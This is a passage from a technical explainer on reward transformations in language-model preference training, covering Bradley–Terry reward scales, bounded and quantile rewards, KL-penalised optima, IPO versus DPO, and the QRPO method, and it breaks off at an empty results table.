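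Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, extend the result to many prompts. They prove that two rewards r₁ and r₂ give the same preferences between language models exactly when r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), where a > 0 is the same for every prompt x. The constant b can vary with the prompt because it adds the same amount to every model's average reward. If a also varied, it would change how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another. Transforming the reward separately for each prompt can therefore alter these trade-offs, even if each transformation is linear.

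Whitfill and Slocum also show that knowing which response won each comparison is not always enough to identify the best model. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a question of style. A developer who cares mostly about medicine and one who cares mostly about style could label every pair of responses identically and still prefer different models. An algorithm given only those labels must choose the same model for both developers, so at least one of them does not get the model they prefer.

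They tested a remedy on pairs of models that differed on three prompts. Labellers compared the responses, stated how much they would pay for each improvement, and said which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured a model at least as good as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO trained on the comparisons alone. This shows that strength of preference is useful information, but the test adjusted only the mixing weight between two fixed models, so it doesn't show how much that information would help in full-scale training.

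### Does the raw scale deserve to be kept?

A transformation that changes preferences between gambles does harm only if the raw reward ranked the gambles correctly, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model does not ensure this. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved response in both cases, so the fitted reward gaps would be similar even though the second improvement matters far more. The gap measures how reliably people agree on which response is better, not how much better it is.

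Diminishing returns are another reason to doubt the raw scale. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that beat a good reference response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their raw rewards differ by 2.3, so with β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10. A user would hardly notice the difference between the responses, and a learned reward model probably could not detect it reliably. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the win probability, the factor is 1.01.

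When people disagree, comparisons reveal even less about scale. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A to response B. If each of them gains 1 unit of welfare from A and each of the others gains 10 from B, then B produces more total welfare. If the amounts are swapped, A does. A gets 60% of the votes in both cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes more generally that comparisons cannot identify exactly which response maximises welfare, although a policy learned from them may come close.

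The way developers collect comparisons can also replace the original scale with another one. In a common procedure, the developer draws N responses, takes the best as the winner, and pairs it with a losing response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, calculate what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data with unlimited samples. If the loser is an independent draw from the same model, the fitted reward is the logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-N is to return a response than the model is to produce it. When there are no ties and each response has a small probability, this is approximately

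(N − 1)·log F(y) + a constant,

where F(y) is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than y. The formula preserves the original ranking but retains nothing else of the original scores. With N = 4, a response at the median scores 2.1 below the top response whether the original gap was 1 or 1,000. In practice, the loser usually comes from the same N draws as the winner. The better of any two responses then wins every comparison between them, so the best-fitting gap is infinite unless something limits the scores.

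Keeping the raw scale therefore makes the most sense when large rewards represent large real gains or losses. Kwa and colleagues note that a policy trained on a bounded transformation has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account, so the transformed reward can fail to reflect what people want. They add that the transformation may do no harm if the raw reward was not the intended one.

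### When is a bounded reward "without loss of generality"?

If rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning have known bounds, a theorist can assume "without loss of generality" that they lie between 0 and 1. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, replacing each reward r with cr + d, where c > 0, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* similarly subtracts the lowest possible reward so that no reward is negative.

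These are both positive linear maps, so they cannot make an unbounded reward bounded. In penalised training, they also do not improve a bound that depends on D/β, where D is the range of the rewards. Dividing the rewards by 100 preserves the optimal policy only if the developer also divides β by 100, which leaves D/β unchanged. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) names bounded rewards as the main limitation of its results and proposes an extension to unbounded ones.

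Preference data determine rewards only up to an added constant, which creates a further problem for non-linear transformations. Adding 100 to the rewards 0, 1 and 10 changes no predicted preference, but r/(1 + r) maps the new rewards to 0.9901, 0.9902 and 0.9910. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the optimal policy then gives the best response a probability of 33.4%, compared with 48.4% without the added 100. Wang and colleagues observe that every non-linear transformation is sensitive to this arbitrary constant. They remove it by subtracting the reward of a chosen reference response to the same prompt before applying the transformation.

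#### The comparison step fails

*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that if labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, the score with the lowest expected loss has the same differences between responses as r. A transformed reward h(r) keeps those differences only if h does nothing but add a constant. Any other strictly increasing h predicts the wrong preference probabilities for at least some pairs.

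Rewards between 0 and 1 cannot represent a preference stronger than σ(1), or about 73%. In the three-response example, the middle response should beat the worst 73% of the time, and the best should beat the middle 99.99% of the time. The transformed rewards instead predict 62% and 60%. Multiplying them by 22 corrects the second prediction but raises the first to 99.998%, when it should be 73%. It also widens their range from 1 to 22, which brings back a large exponential factor in R_max.

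Theorems that assume rewards between 0 and 1 usually apply to a reward fitted within that range, rather than a raw reward transformed after fitting. Suppose labellers compare all three pairs equally often and the data are unlimited. The best-fitting rewards between 0 and 1 are then 0 for the worst response, 0 for the middle one and 1 for the best. Because the best response wins almost every comparison, the fit puts it as far as possible above the other two. This leaves the worst and middle responses tied, although the middle one wins 73% of their comparisons. Restricting the range during fitting can therefore lose part of the ranking that a transformation after fitting would have kept.

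A developer can fit the raw reward without a range limit and transform it afterwards. The labels then satisfy the assumed model, but a general bound on the error in the differences between raw rewards still requires a limit on those differences. An exception is when the transformed reward is the probability of winning against a fixed opponent. The proof can then avoid inverting σ, because comparisons estimate that probability directly.

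#### The other steps hold for the transformed reward

Once the reward lies between 0 and 1, the steps that do not involve labels work no matter how heavy the tail of the raw reward was. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 samples are enough to estimate the average transformed reward to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The partition function lies between 1 and exp(1/β), so an optimal policy always exists.

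The limit on how far that policy can shift from the reference model also holds. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses this limit too. For rewards between 0 and 1, a response's probability can increase by at most a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. Two policies with a small divergence between them also have similar average transformed rewards.

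However, these guarantees apply to h(r), and a small loss in h(r) can correspond to an arbitrarily large loss in r. For example, two responses with raw rewards of 999 and one million have transformed rewards of 0.999 and 0.999999. A policy that always gives the first response instead of the second loses less than 0.001 on the transformed scale but 999,001 on the raw scale.

The same is true of every bounded increasing function h of a reward with no upper limit. For any ε > 0, there is a score s beyond which h can rise by less than ε. A response that scores s + M then beats one that scores s by M on the raw scale but by less than ε on the transformed scale, however large M is.

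When the raw reward has an upper limit, the loss in transformed reward bounds the loss in raw reward. If the best response scores R, and a policy's average of r/(1 + r) is within ε of that response's transformed reward, then the policy's average raw reward is within (1 + R)²·ε of R. With ε = 0.001, the raw loss is at most 0.12 if R is 10. If R is 1,000, the bound is 1,002, but no policy can lose more than 1,000 because rewards lie between 0 and R. The proof covers comparisons with the best response, but when two arbitrary policies are compared, the one with the higher average transformed reward can have the lower average raw reward, as happens with the 80/20 mixture.

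### Is a correct ranking enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, a requirement they call order consistency. Whenever one prompt–response pair has a higher true reward than another, its learned reward must also be higher, so the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. Sun and colleagues accept that such a function may change the preference probabilities but maintain that it "won't affect optimization results". This is correct for best-of-N, but the three-response example shows that it is false for training with a KL penalty.

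One alternative to Bradley–Terry is a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The log-odds of the prediction serve as the reward. If every response faces opponents from the same distribution, a better response wins more often on average, so an accurate classifier recovers the true ranking. The method does not require the predicted win probabilities to depend on differences between scores.

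Sun and colleagues also bound how often a learned ranking agrees with the true one, given how often it agrees with the labels. The bound guarantees the correct order for 90% of pairs only if the model agrees with at least 99.94% of labels. No model can predict random labelling errors, so a model can agree this often only if labellers almost never make them. In the paper's simulations, between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong.

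The experiments covered more than 12,000 configurations and used existing reward models in place of human labellers. The classifiers generally outperformed Bradley–Terry models and were more robust to noisy labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Every test used best-of-N selection, picking the highest-scoring of 500 responses, partly because training a policy for each configuration would have cost too much. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, so the results don't show whether a correct ranking is enough for policy training.

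Razin and colleagues find that a reward model can rank responses correctly and still make training slow. Policy-gradient training repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. If the responses that the model usually produces all have nearly the same reward, the adjustments are tiny, even if the rewards rank those responses perfectly. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward under the starting policy. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower limit tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to reach a gain that training with a much less accurate one reaches quickly.

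To test this, they took a reward model as the true reward and moved its scores closer together without changing their order. After they normalised all the reward models to a common scale, the variance was 0.11 for the compressed reward and 0.26 for the true one. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each reward. The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. In longer runs with the less accurate models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Training on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy.

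## How does comparison with the reference model turn any reward into a number from 0 to 1?

A map such as r/(1 + r) gives a different policy when a developer adds a constant to every raw score, although comparisons can't determine that constant. Ranking each response against the reference model's own responses avoids the problem. The quantile reward of a response is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting one half. If y' is an independent draw from the reference model,

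q(x, y) = P(r(x, y') < r(x, y)) + ½·P(r(x, y') = r(x, y)).

A response that outscores 90% of the reference model's responses and ties with none has a quantile reward of 0.9, whatever its raw score. If the reference model gives three responses with equal probability, their quantile rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, because each one outscores those below it and ties with itself, and a tie counts as half a win.

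Balashankar and colleagues use this definition and call q the calibrated reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, count ties in full, so their version is F(r(x, y)), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the reference model's scores. The two versions agree when ties have probability zero.

### Why the shape of the raw tail disappears

A developer can double the scores, cube them or add a different constant for each prompt without changing q, because a strictly increasing transformation doesn't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher.

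When the scores are continuous, the quantile rewards of the reference model's responses are also uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Let R be the score of a random reference response, and let a be any number between 0 and 1. Since F is continuous, there is a largest score t with F(t) = a. F never decreases, so F(R) is at most a exactly when R is at most t, which happens with probability F(t) = a. This holds for every a, so F(R) is uniform.

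The table shows which raw scores correspond to the same quantile reward under three distributions with very different tails.

| Quantile reward | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, P(R > t) = 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 0.999999 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

In the Pareto case, raising the original reward from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 0.0001 to the quantile reward, so the policy gains almost nothing from the increase.

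### The optimal policy

With the quantile reward in the penalised objective, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(q/β)/Z. Because q is uniform under the reference model, the partition function is an elementary integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β·(exp(1/β) − 1).

Under the optimal policy, the quantile reward has density exp(u/β)/Z at u. Its mean is 1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is that mean divided by β, minus log Z. For small β, the mean is close to 1 − β and the divergence is close to log(1/β) − 1.

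At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203, the mean quantile is 0.90 and the divergence is 1.30. The top response gains the most, becoming about 10 times as likely. The median response falls to 6.7% of its original probability, and the worst falls to 0.05%. A response gains probability only if its quantile exceeds β·log Z, which is 0.77, so 77% of the reference model's responses become less likely.

| β | Mean quantile | KL divergence | Largest increase in probability | Share of responses that gain |
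|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 1.6 times | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 10 times | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 100 times | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 5.9 | 1,000 times | 0.7% |

These figures apply to every prompt, every continuous reward and every reference model. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the win rate and the divergence of the optimal policy depend only on β and whatever function is applied to the quantile, since neither the raw reward nor the reference model appears in the density. With a raw reward, the divergence can also depend on how widely the scores vary on each prompt. If the scores are normal with standard deviation s, the divergence is s²/(2β²), so at β = 0.1 it is 50 on a prompt where s is 1 and 200 on a prompt where s is 2.

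The 10-fold cap is much tighter than the general limit for rewards between 0 and 1, which is a factor of exp(1/β), or about 22,000, at the same β. A response can approach the general limit if it is rare and has a reward of 1 while all the others have a reward of 0. Quantile rewards can't be distributed this way, because half of the reference model's responses have quantiles above one half. Under the 10-fold cap, a response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ can reach a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ at most, however high its raw score is.

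Repeated training raises the cap on how much the top response's probability can grow. Matrenok and colleagues point out that quantiles become less informative once the policy is far better than the reference model, and they suggest replacing the reference model with the latest policy and training again. They show that k rounds with a fixed reward and penalty weight β have the same optimum as one round with weight β/k. With fixed quantiles and β = 0.1, three rounds therefore raise the cap from a factor of 10 to a factor of 30. If the developer instead recomputes the quantiles against each new reference model, each round can multiply the top response's probability by 10, so the cap after three rounds is a factor of 1,000.

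### Best-of-N and the logarithm of the quantile

Best-of-10 sampling moves the output about as far from the reference model as training with β = 0.1 does. Its quantile density is 10u⁹, which also reaches 10 at the top. Its win rate is 10/11, or 0.91, and its divergence is log 10 − 0.9, or 1.40. It reduces the probability of ordinary responses more, leaving the median response with 2.0% of its original probability. Part of its higher win rate comes from its higher divergence. With β lowered to 0.0905, the policy trained on the quantile reward also has a divergence of 1.40, and its win rate is 0.9095, compared with 0.9091 for best-of-10.

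The logarithm of the quantile reproduces best-of-N exactly. With reward log q, the factor exp(log q/β) is q^(1/β), so the optimal policy has quantile density

(1/β + 1)·u^(1/β).

The density for best-of-N is N·u^(N−1), and the two agree when β = 1/(N − 1). Best-of-10 therefore requires β = 1/9, while β = 0.1 gives best-of-11. Matrenok and colleagues credit this result to two earlier methods, BOND and vBoN. Both are forms of best-of-N distillation, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-N with one draw instead of N. The reward log q has no lower limit, but its upper limit of 0 keeps Z finite, with a value of 1/N.

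The quantile and its logarithm have similar optima because a small β concentrates the policy near the top quantile, where log u is almost the same as u − 1. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence of the policy optimal for q from the one optimal for log q is only 0.035. Matrenok and colleagues prove a more general result for smooth increasing functions of the quantile that are finite and have a positive slope at 1. Once β is adjusted for that slope, the divergence between any two such optima shrinks at least in proportion to β. The choice of function therefore matters most when the penalty is strong, although it can also affect how easily training finds the optimum.

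### What ties change

The results above assume continuous scores, but a language model has a finite set of possible responses, and some tasks have only a few possible scores. If ties get half credit, a score with probability p receives the midpoint of an interval of length p on the quantile scale, so the exact Z is the midpoint-rule approximation to the integral. For 100 equally likely scores and β = 0.1, it differs from the continuous formula by about 0.04%. Giving ties full credit uses the right-hand end of each interval, which makes Z about 5% too large in the same example.

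The two conventions differ far more when the reward is simply right or wrong. Suppose the reference model answers a hard question correctly one time in a thousand. With half credit for ties, wrong answers have a quantile reward of 0.4995 and right answers 0.9995. The gap is one half, as it would be for any success rate. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers correctly 13% of the time. With ties counted in full, wrong answers receive 0.999 and right answers 1, and the optimal success rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.101%.

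Half credit thus gives a much stronger signal on hard questions, but it breaks the 10-fold cap, since the probability of a right answer rises 129-fold in this example. The quantile reward with half credit averages one half under the reference model, because two independent responses are equally likely to beat each other. By Jensen's inequality, Z is then at least exp(1/(2β)), so no response can become more than exp(1/(2β)) times as likely, which is 148 times at β = 0.1. If ties count in full, the quantile rewards are stochastically at least as high as in the continuous case, so Z is at least as large and the cap of about 10 still holds.

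### A partition function that needs no estimate

A known partition function also permits a simpler kind of training. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives, for every single response,

β·log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = reward − β·log Z(x).

If Z is known, a developer can train the policy by regression, adjusting the left-hand side of the equation to match the right for one response at a time. Z is usually unknown, so methods such as DPO work with pairs of responses and subtract one response's equation from the other's, which cancels Z.

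Matrenok and colleagues observe that Z depends on the reference model only through the distribution of its rewards, so Z can be computed exactly if that distribution is known. Nobody knows the distribution of a raw reward, but a developer can transform the reward into one with a known distribution, and the quantile reward is the obvious candidate. Their method, QRPO, uses q as the reward and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. At β = 0.1, the target for each response is its quantile minus 0.77.

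Estimating Z for a raw reward can be hopeless. For the Pareto distribution in the table it is infinite at every β, so no estimate can converge. Even for a standard normal reward, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate at β = 0.1 needs about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. The variance of exp(R/β) is so large that the average of n draws has a relative standard error of

√((exp(1/β²) − 1)/n).

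This equals 1 when n is about e¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³, while the paper gives 10⁴⁰. Both figures overstate the sample size needed, because most of the variance comes from draws so extreme that a usable estimate could omit them. But exactly half of Z comes from scores above 10, and any realistic sample would miss at least that half. Ten reference responses, however, are enough to estimate a quantile with a standard error of 0.16 or less.

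The same argument works for other functions of the quantile. If the reward is f(q), the partition function Z is the integral of exp(f(u)/β) over u from 0 to 1, which a developer can compute once for all prompts. Ranking removes the raw reward's tail, so the tail of the final reward depends on f. Z is finite whenever f has an upper limit, and sometimes when it has none. For example, the inverse of the normal distribution function turns uniform quantiles into normal scores and gives Z = exp(1/(2β²)). The inverse of the Pareto distribution function would restore the heavy tail and make Z infinite again.

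### Maximising the win rate

Since a policy's win rate is the average quantile reward of its responses, training with the quantile reward maximises

win rate − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

No policy with the same divergence has a higher win rate than this one, as judged by the reward r. If people rank responses differently from r, the policy is optimal for the wrong ranking, and the transformation does not correct this.

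The win-rate objective is also a special case of a family that Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced to study RLHF and DPO together. Let p(y ≻ y') be the probability that people prefer y to y'. The general objective is

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y' comes from a fixed comparison model μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. With Ψ(p) = p, the method is called identity preference optimisation (IPO). If μ is the reference model and the higher score always wins, the average of p(y ≻ y') over y' is exactly q.

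*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the family contains standard RLHF and DPO if Ψ is instead the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are the reward gap, whose average over y' is the raw reward minus a constant. IPO and standard RLHF therefore give different weights to the same increase in win probability. An increase from 50% to 60% adds 0.1 under IPO and 0.41 in log-odds, while an increase from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009 under IPO and 2.3 in log-odds.

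#### Why IPO uses a bounded function

The log-odds become infinite when one response always wins. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair. This is IPO's argument against DPO. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises it, DPO overfits the data at the expense of the penalty when preferences are deterministic or nearly so.

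This can happen even when real preferences are not deterministic. If a dataset contains each pair only once, the winner's observed win rate is 100%, even if the next labeller would have disagreed. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that both reward models and DPO have this problem. A separate reward model may still reduce the problem, since weight decay, for example, keeps the gaps between its rewards finite. *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) attributes DPO's overfitting to the combination of the unbounded Ψ and the absence of an explicit reward model.

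IPO gives each pair a finite target. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, its loss, as given in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), is

(g(y_w) − g(y_l) − ½)², where g(y) = β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

At β = 0.1, IPO's loss for a single pair is lowest when the winner's odds against the loser are e⁵, or about 148, times their original value. DPO's loss keeps falling as the odds increase. The same survey mentions a synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it, but a synthetic experiment is weak evidence of how often the problem matters for language models.

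IPO's target of ½ for every pair can lead to the quantile reward, even though no g can meet that target on every pair. If A beats B and B beats C, the two gaps of ½ add up to a gap of 1 between A and C, but the target for that pair is also ½. The least-squares solution is therefore a compromise. Suppose both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference model. Then, for any response y, the least-squares solution makes the average of g(y) − g(y') over opponents y' equal to the average target. The target is ½ when y wins and −½ when it loses, so its average is the probability that y wins, which is q(y), minus ½. Thus g(y) equals q(y) plus a constant, which is the condition for the optimal policy under the quantile reward. IPO can reach this policy without computing any quantiles.

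The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. *Preference as Reward* observes that this loss controls the ratio of their probabilities but doesn't keep either probability near its reference value. Dividing both probabilities by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged, and with limited data, the probability taken from them could go to unlabelled responses. QRPO's regression has a separate target for each response, so that change would increase its loss.

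The rewards also depend on the comparison model, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) keeps separate from the reference model when deriving IPO's optimum. If the comparison model is so weak that every response from the reference model beats its responses at least 99% of the time, all the rewards lie between 0.99 and 1. At β = 0.1, no response can then become more than about 1.1 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The rewards are still between 0 and 1, but they are no longer uniformly distributed under the reference model, so the formula for Z no longer applies.

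### Noisy preferences

The quantile reward assumes that the response with the higher score always wins. If people choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, the corresponding reward is the average probability of beating a reference response:

q̃(x, y) = E[σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))], with y' drawn from the reference model.

Like the quantile reward, the average Bradley-Terry win probability against the reference model's responses lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the raw reward, but it also depends on the size of the gaps between raw rewards. For three equally likely responses with raw rewards of 0, 1 and 10, it is 0.26, 0.41 and 0.83, while the quantile rewards are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. The worst and middle responses are closer together than under the quantile reward because the middle response beats the worst only 73% of the time.

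The noisy version's behavior depends on how spread out the raw scores are. Multiplying the three scores by 100 makes the winner of almost every comparison certain, so the noisy version approaches the quantile reward. Dividing them by 100 instead gives rewards of 0.491, 0.493 and 0.516. Over such small gaps the logistic function is nearly straight, with a slope of ¼, so the noisy version is close to ½ + ¼ × (raw score − average). Training on it then has almost the same optimum as training on the raw reward with a penalty weight of 4β.

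A heavy tail in the raw reward is harmless here too, because no win probability exceeds 1. The noisy version also averages one half under the reference model, so the cap of exp(1/(2β)) applies. But the distribution is no longer uniform, Z is no longer known in advance, and a strictly increasing transformation of the raw reward can change the optimum.

The noisy version is easy to measure. A developer can ask labellers to compare a response with each of 100 random reference responses. The fraction of comparisons it wins estimates q̃ with a standard error of at most 0.05. This requires neither inverting σ nor assuming the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their preferences, but each response still has an average win probability.

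### When users will sample the trained model several times

A policy that maximises the ordinary win rate may not be the best choice if developers later apply best-of-N to its output. Balashankar and colleagues therefore maximise the win rate measured after applying such a procedure to both the trained policy and the reference model, minus the usual KL penalty. They show that some transformed reward always makes ordinary KL-penalised training produce the best policy for this objective. If π† is that policy, training with the reward β·log(π†/π_ref) produces π†. The proof doesn't show how to find this reward in practice, because the formula requires already knowing π†.

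A second result describes that reward through its effect on the win rate. The reward of a response must equal the rate at which the final win rate changes as the policy gives that response more probability. For ordinary sampling, this rate is the quantile reward. For best-of-N, let G(u) be the share of the trained policy's responses with quantile u or lower. The reward is then an increasing function of the quantile with slope

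N²·(u·G(u))^(N−1).

With N = 4 and a policy that still equals the reference model, the slope is 0.25 at the median and 16 at the top. Improving a mediocre response matters little, because best-of-4 will probably discard it. If an attacker instead draws N responses and keeps the worst, hoping for an unsafe one, the slope is N²·((1 − u)·(1 − G(u)))^(N−1), which is steepest at the bottom.

The formula is circular, because G depends on the policy and the policy depends on the reward. Balashankar and colleagues solve it by updating the policy and the reward in turn. This would be impractical for a real language model, but the win rate and the divergence do not depend on the model or the raw reward. They can therefore do the calculation for a toy model whose responses are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The solution transfers to any continuous model if the procedure selects responses only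 by their rank, which excludes majority voting because it returns the most frequent answer.

In these calculations, the quantile and its logarithm were nearly optimal for the ordinary win rate but suboptimal for best-of-4, where exp(10u) did almost as well as the solution of the circular equations. For an attacker who keeps the worst of four responses, −exp(−10u) was almost as good as the best solution. Both functions are bounded for u from 0 to 1, so Z stays finite for any raw reward. More than 99% of the increase in exp(10u) occurs over the upper half of the quantiles, while more than 99% of the increase in −exp(−10u) occurs over the lower half.

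## How is the quantile reward estimated, and how well does it train language models?

A developer cannot rank a response against every text that the reference model might produce, so practical methods estimate its quantile from a sample:

1. For each training prompt, draw n responses from the reference model.
2. Score them with the reward model and store the scores.
3. Score each training response to the same prompt, and compute the share of the n stored scores that it equals or exceeds. (Some methods give ties half credit.)
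4. If desired, apply a further function to that share, such as exp(10u).
5. Train the policy with the result as its reward.

The first two steps take place before training and need repeating only if the developer changes the reference model. Many systems use sampling settings that make a model's output less random than its true distribution. Matrenok and colleagues turned off all such adjustments for the reference responses. In early experiments, less random sampling made the reference scores less varied and the trained models worse.

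### The sampling error

Suppose a response has true quantile q and no scores tie. Each reference score falls below it with probability q, so the estimated quantile has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/n).

With a true quantile of q = 0.9 and n = 20 reference scores, the standard error of the estimated quantile is 0.067. In 12% of cases (0.9²⁰), all 20 reference scores are lower than the response's score, so its estimated quantile is 1, the highest possible value. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the true quantile would make this response 3.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, while an estimate of 1 raises that to 10 times.

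| True quantile | Standard error, n = 20 | Chance of an estimate of 1, n = 20 | Reference responses needed for a 95% chance that at least one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 12% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.022 | 82% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 98% | 2,995 |

The estimate's standard error shrinks near the top quantiles, but the differences between good responses shrink faster. With n = 20 reference scores, responses at quantiles 0.99 and 0.999 receive the same estimate 83% of the time, because no reference score falls between them. The estimates never put two responses to the same prompt in the wrong order, because both are compared with the same reference scores.

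If training uses the policy's own latest responses, more of them tie for the highest estimated reward as the policy improves. With the plain quantile reward and β = 0.01, the optimal policy has an average quantile of 0.99. About half of its responses would outscore all of 100 reference responses, so they would all get the same estimated reward. Updating the reference model makes their estimated rewards differ again, but it requires sampling new reference responses for every prompt. If training uses a fixed set of responses, ties don't become more common over time, but they are common from the start if a model much stronger than the reference model wrote the responses.

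Balashankar and colleagues bound the estimation error for all responses to a prompt at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true quantile. For n = 100 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.136.

These errors average out for the plain quantile, because the expected share of reference scores below a response is exactly q, but they bias a curved function of the quantile. For a response at q = 0.9, the average of exp(10u) over possible samples is 22% too high with n = 20 and 4.5% too high with n = 100. The logarithm is worse at the bottom of the scale, where a response that scores below every reference response receives log 0, or minus infinity, unless the developer sets a floor.

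### Rewards with few possible values

The closed-form partition function Z assumes that the reference model's quantiles are uniform, which fails if many responses share a score. Suppose the reference model answers an easy question correctly 60% of the time and ties count in full, so that every correct answer has a quantile of 1. At β = 0.1, the target policy under the formula for continuous scores would make each correct answer 10 times as likely, for a total probability of 600%. The correct Z for this question is six times as large, so each correct answer becomes only 1.67 times as likely and the total is almost exactly 100%.

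Matrenok and colleagues recommend a separate calculation when a reward has fewer than about ten possible values. The developer counts how often each value occurs among the reference responses and computes, for each prompt,

Z(x) ≈ Σᵢ p̂ᵢ · exp(F̂ᵢ/β),

where p̂ᵢ is the observed share of responses with the i-th value and F̂ᵢ the share with that value or a lower one. They left testing this version to future work.

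In their programming experiment, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. Most problems had about 100 tests, so they treated this share as continuous. They preferred it to an all-or-nothing reward partly because some tests cover cases that the problem statement leaves undefined, so a sound program may fail one. Many programs can still tie at a pass rate of 0% or 100%. Ties at 0% do little harm, because the top quantiles contribute most of Z. If 70% of reference programs pass no tests and the rest have distinct scores, the quantile above which a response gains probability rises only from 0.77 to 0.80 at β = 0.1. Ties at 100%, however, create the same impossible target as in the easy question.

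Ties cause a different problem in methods that subtract a quantile from the reward instead of replacing the reward with a rank. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training in which a quantile of the batch's rewards is the baseline, the level above which a response gains probability. When rewards are 0 or 1, this baseline is also either 0 or 1. MC-GRPO, a 2026 method, uses the median. If at most half of the answers to a question are correct, the median is 0 and the model learns only from the correct answers. It switches abruptly to learning only from the wrong answers once more than half are correct.

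When the quantile reward gives half credit for ties, correct and wrong answers both contribute at every success rate. If a share p of the reference answers is correct, subtracting the average quantile of ½ leaves (1 − p)/2 for a correct answer and −p/2 for a wrong one. These values are half of those from subtracting the average raw reward, so when answers are either right or wrong, using quantiles changes only the scale of the centered reward.

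### QRPO on chat tasks

Matrenok and colleagues, a group at the Swiss university EPFL, tested their own regression method, QRPO. Its loss is the average of

(q̂ − 1 − β·log β − β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)))²,

where q̂ is the estimated quantile. This form approximates Z by β·exp(1/β), which makes almost no difference for β of 0.1 or less.

The experiments compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, which all learn from stored responses. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their raw rewards. SimPO resembles DPO but uses no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

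The starting models were a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, neither of which had gone through preference training. Of the two chat datasets, Magpie-Air has 98,000 training prompts with responses from a stronger Llama model, and UltraFeedback has about 61,000 with responses from many models. A reward model called ArmoRM supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL. It also ranked the pairs for DPO and SimPO, except the original UltraFeedback pairs, which GPT-4 had labelled. Each method had 225 training runs, and the model to report was chosen using a separate validation set.

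The main chat test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 questions against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives win rates corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The last row gives the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Task | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
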